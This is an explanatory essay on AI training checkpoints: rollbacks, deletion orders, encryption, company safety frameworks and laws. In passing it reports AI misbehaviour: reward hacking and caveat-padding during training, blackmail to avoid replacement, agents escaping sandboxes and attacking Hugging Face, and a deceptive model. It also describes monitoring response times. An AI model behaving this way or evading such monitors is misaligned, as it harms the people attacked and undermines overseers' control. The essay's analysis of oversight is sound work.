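OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because it still had the previous version. Developers can also use an old checkpoint to recover a training run that has gone wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking while training Mythos Preview with RL. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It had apparently learned this from tasks whose instructions did mention a reviewer. It was also gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

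Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits. It also changed the training tasks so that the model wouldn't learn them again. A final safety pass might have suppressed the habits, but some trace of them could have survived. Resuming from the earlier checkpoint avoided that risk, at least for habits that began in those three days.

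Returning to an earlier checkpoint works only if the company notices the problem in time and still has a good enough checkpoint. A company that keeps checkpoints for only three days can't undo a problem that it finds on the fourth day. Anthropic didn't notice Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in its training. More recently, its automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use for longer.

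A company doesn't have to keep every checkpoint. Suppose a training run lasts 60 days and produces one checkpoint a day. If the company keeps the last seven and one from each earlier week, it ends up with about 15 files instead of 60. It can still get back to nearly any point by repeating less than a week of training.

A rollback also leaves behind the checkpoints from the abandoned days of training, which contain the behaviour the company wanted to remove. They could be useful for studying how that behaviour formed, but they need at least as much protection as other checkpoints, and staff shouldn't be able to load one by accident.

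Investigators also need old weights. Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 break-in, which they couldn't have done with the transcripts alone. OpenAI kept the checkpoints of the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack and could therefore examine them later. An auditor checking a company's claims about how a model changed during training needs earlier versions of the model too.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of models it put into significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, some users' attachment to particular models, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It also worried that a model facing permanent replacement might misbehave to avoid it, as Claude Opus 4 had when it resorted to blackmail in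 a fictional scenario.

The promise doesn't cover every checkpoint, but its second part could cover an interim model that staff used widely. Anthropic can't delete the weights the promise covers, so it has to keep the risk of their theft low for as long as the company exists. It can still delete the many checkpoints that nobody used.

### Orders to destroy models

A company may also have to delete models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy models or algorithms built with improperly obtained data.

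In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached a settlement with Everalbum, whose photo storage app had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Everalbum had to delete that data and any models it had built even partly from it. In 2022 the FTC required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from information it had collected from children without their parents' permission. The 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required the company to tell third parties to delete what they held.

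None of these cases involved a large language model. If the FTC applied the Everalbum wording to such a model, the order would cover every checkpoint saved after the data entered training, along with compressed copies and fine-tuned variants. Training the finished model further wouldn't satisfy the order.

A checkpoint saved before the data was used in training would fall outside such an order, and it could save the company a lot of work. If the data was used in instruction tuning, the company could go back to the base model and repeat only the later stages. An earlier checkpoint helps much less with pretraining data, because developers usually shuffle it. Pages from one website may then be spread across the whole run, in which case the company would have to restart training from the beginning.

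### How would anyone know?

The Everalbum order required the company to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. That gives executives a strong reason to tell the truth, but it doesn't prove that every copy is gone. An inspector can confirm that a file is no longer on a known disk but can't rule out a copy on a disk that nobody mentioned, and a copy of a model works as well as the original.

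Even an honest company can overlook a checkpoint. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had an urgent reason to find every checkpoint in use from the prototype's family, but it still missed one at first. Backups, copies on partners' servers and files with unhelpful names would be harder to find than checkpoints in use.

Encryption partly solves this problem. If every stored copy of a model is unreadable without the same key, the company can destroy the key instead of finding and deleting every copy. RAND's level 2 already includes keeping encryption keys in a dedicated management system. But this method works only if the key has no backup, and it doesn't affect copies that someone saved without encryption.

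That can happen easily because a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. RAND recommended confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights even while the model is running. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technology feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production.

A company has to use such hardware from the first checkpoint onwards, because encrypting the files on the day a deletion order arrives doesn't affect copies made earlier. If the company has logged every copy since training began, an inspector can at least compare the log with the files on the disks and ask about anything missing.

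## What company policies and laws require before release

Under OpenAI's written policy, final safety training is one safeguard among several. For its most dangerous models, the company requires protection during training. California, New York and the European Union also require companies to address some risks before release. But most of these rules refer to a "model" or a "deployment" and hardly mention checkpoints, so it is often unclear whether they cover earlier checkpoints.

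### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with AI abilities that could lead to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. The table shows them for cyberattacks.

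| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of serious flaws | Security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | Safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model |

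At the High level, OpenAI must protect an interim model against theft, but it doesn't have to add safeguards against misuse until it releases the model outside the company. The misalignment safeguards apply only to "large-scale" internal use. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack had only a few users, so this requirement may not have covered it.

OpenAI lists several ways to stop malicious users from getting dangerous help, including refusal training, unlearning, data filtering, monitoring and limiting access to trusted people. One or more of these can be enough for each route to harm, so very strong refusal training could in principle meet the requirement on misuse. It wouldn't meet the separate requirement for security controls, such as encryption and strict limits on who can use the model.

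Under the framework, OpenAI also may not repeat the capability tests on a model that refuses requests and treat low scores as proof of safety. It tests a version that almost never refuses and assesses the safeguards separately.

OpenAI mostly applies its Preparedness Framework to deployments, including important agents that only its staff use. If it expects a severe risk before deployment, it will also "select an appropriate checkpoint during development" for the framework to cover. Only the general security controls apply to the other intermediate checkpoints.

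OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for versions it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below the High threshold, unless there is reason to think they have become much more capable. This is sensible for a compressed copy of a weak model, but the rule doesn't cover copies of a model that has already crossed the threshold.

### The first Critical model

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The 2025 text specifies them only for the High level.

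OpenAI slowed development but did not stop it completely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Some Astra training and testing met new security requirements, but many other Astra workloads were still on hold. The company restarted its largest RL run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

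OpenAI's new requirements cover much more of the training process than its old ones. The company now wants stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and it applies its main alignment methods at more stages of RL on its most capable models. After agents got out through a shared service in July, it also isolated its research computers more tightly, so that breaking into one service should not be enough to reach the internet.

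Before August, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use and RL training of its most advanced models. It now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring for every use with tools.

A detector inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes possible problems to AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A model could therefore continue the activity for an hour after the system first detects a problem.

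All this makes interim models safer to run, but it does much less for a checkpoint in storage, where the main protections are encryption and access limits.

Refusal training is still part of the plan. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made five would succeed at least once with a probability of

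1 − 0.915⁵ ≈ 36%

Real attempts aren't independent, since a trick that fails once will often fail again. Still, the gap is large enough to explain why OpenAI adds classifiers, monitoring and restricted access. OpenAI also warns that monitoring can't replace good alignment as models become more capable.

### Safety reviews during training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to predict than aircraft or reactors.

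IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's proposed safety principles for training frontier AI. Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models, so that they can remove its influence. Few other company proposals deal with hazards passing from one model to the next.

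Another guideline gives companies a reason to keep running unfinished models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to use checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack their own sandboxes and find weaknesses. Each checkpoint would need a safety analysis first. But the guidelines cover only RL, not internal or external deployment.

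OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a wider system. A model now has to pass one safety review to move from research to internal use, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It also believes frontier training should take place without live internet access.

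Once staff start using a model for practical work, it may have access to the internet, Slack and the company's code. OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment at this stage. Safety training that began after internal use, shortly before the public launch, would come too late to support that reliance.

A developer might keep using a model's weights after the model fails a review. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. But according to a newspaper report quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, the company hoped to reuse the same base model for further RL. That could be quite safe if the problems came from Astra's RL, but if some came from pretraining, the next model would start with them too.

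### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic began reviewing models before wide internal use. The 24-hour review missed the worst behaviour, but its timing was right because it came before thousands of sessions on real systems.

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind similarly extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. It had already required these reviews before external launches of models with certain dangerous abilities. Eight months before this update, METR had named Google DeepMind among the companies whose policies focused on testing before public deployment.

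Both companies now examine some models before public release, but neither approach involves testing every checkpoint. A research experiment could easily be too small to count as "wide" or "large-scale" use.

### What the laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against theft and tampering, including by its own staff. It must also explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, such as a model getting around human oversight.

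The phrase "unreleased model weights" seems to fit a stored checkpoint well, but the framework applies to "frontier models", which the law defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning and RL as well as the original training.

Suppose pretraining takes 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations and RL takes another 0.4 × 10²⁶. The finished model, at 1.2 × 10²⁶, is over the law's 10²⁶ threshold, but the base model is under it. If each checkpoint counts as a separate model, the law covers only those from the second half of RL onwards. If they are all versions of one model, it may cover the base model too. The law doesn't mention checkpoints, so either reading is possible. Under both, it would usually cover the checkpoint saved just before a final safety pass.

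SB 53 also leaves the choice of protections to the company. It requires the company to describe its security practices but sets no minimum comparable to RAND's levels, and it doesn't require safety training at any particular stage.

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53. The framework's definition of the risks includes harm from the "storage" of models, but its risk assessments apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get around oversight. An unused checkpoint therefore gets no risk assessment of its own under the framework. It should still benefit from the protections for unreleased weights, which include encryption, detailed logs and approval by more than one person.

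New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version follows SB 53 closely, so it leaves much the same doubt about checkpoints. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies most clearly to earlier checkpoints. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to protecting their most capable models throughout their entire life, until they publish the weights or securely delete them. They also agree to keep a register of every device and location where the weights are stored, which a company needs to find forgotten copies.

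The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act treat the main pretraining run as the start of a model's lifecycle and later development by the same company as part of the same model. On that reading, a mid-pretraining checkpoint is an early state of a protected model, and the company can't leave it unprotected just because the final version is safer. However, the code exempts models less capable than one already available for download, so many early checkpoints may need no protection.

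The AI Act mainly regulates models that a company places on the EU market, so it may not cover a research prototype that nobody intends to sell. The prototype in the Hugging Face attack was of this kind.

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues compared these three sets of rules in a report on internal use for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. All three require developers to plan for risks from internal use. They propose a single risk report that would satisfy all three, covering both AI systems that misbehave on their own and insiders who misuse them. This would help with interim models that staff run, but a stolen checkpoint is mostly a security problem, for which the EU's register of storage locations would be more useful than another report on internal use.

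### The cost of protecting unfinished models

Safeguards during training take considerable resources. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run it. The increase is a smaller share of a whole training run, which also uses computing power to update the weights. If running the model takes 60 of every 100 units, monitoring adds 12. OpenAI also reports that its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

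The delays continued after August. On 20 September, a model in training got onto the internet through a misconfigured network service, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI later complained that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage when it didn't know whether other companies applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed pretraining new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

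A company that spends more on safety can fall behind one that doesn't, and the less careful company may then have the most capable models. OpenAI's 2025 framework accounts for this by letting OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's.

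One good reply is that the money buys early warning. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, when OpenAI replayed the July attack with its new monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In the September incident, the system flagged the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The replay is a fairly easy test, since OpenAI built the system after studying that attack, but the September result came from a real incident.

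The other reply is that shared rules would spread the burden and so remove much of the disadvantage, at least among the companies that followed them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that every company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed level of ability. They did not specify who would enforce this. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

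The cost objection is weakest for stored checkpoints. Moving old files to restricted storage takes a small fraction of the computing power that monitoring does, and deleting unneeded ones saves money.

### Promises and practice

A company may not carry out a duty it has written into its policy. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It again promised to revise the framework in August 2026. Astra reached the Critical level by 1 September, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new version by late November. The company did introduce many new safeguards in the meantime, but outsiders still have no published Critical standard to judge them against.

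Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if it does, it only advises, because the framework lets OpenAI's leadership make decisions without the company's safety advisory group. The board can reverse those decisions.

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework or making false statements about compliance. A $1 million fine is little more than 1% of the reported cost of training GPT-4, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a large AI company's plans, though the publicity might matter more.

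Somebody also has to discover the violation. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report using only the report's text. Reviewers who work this way can find weak arguments but have no way to detect a checkpoint that the company left on the wrong server.
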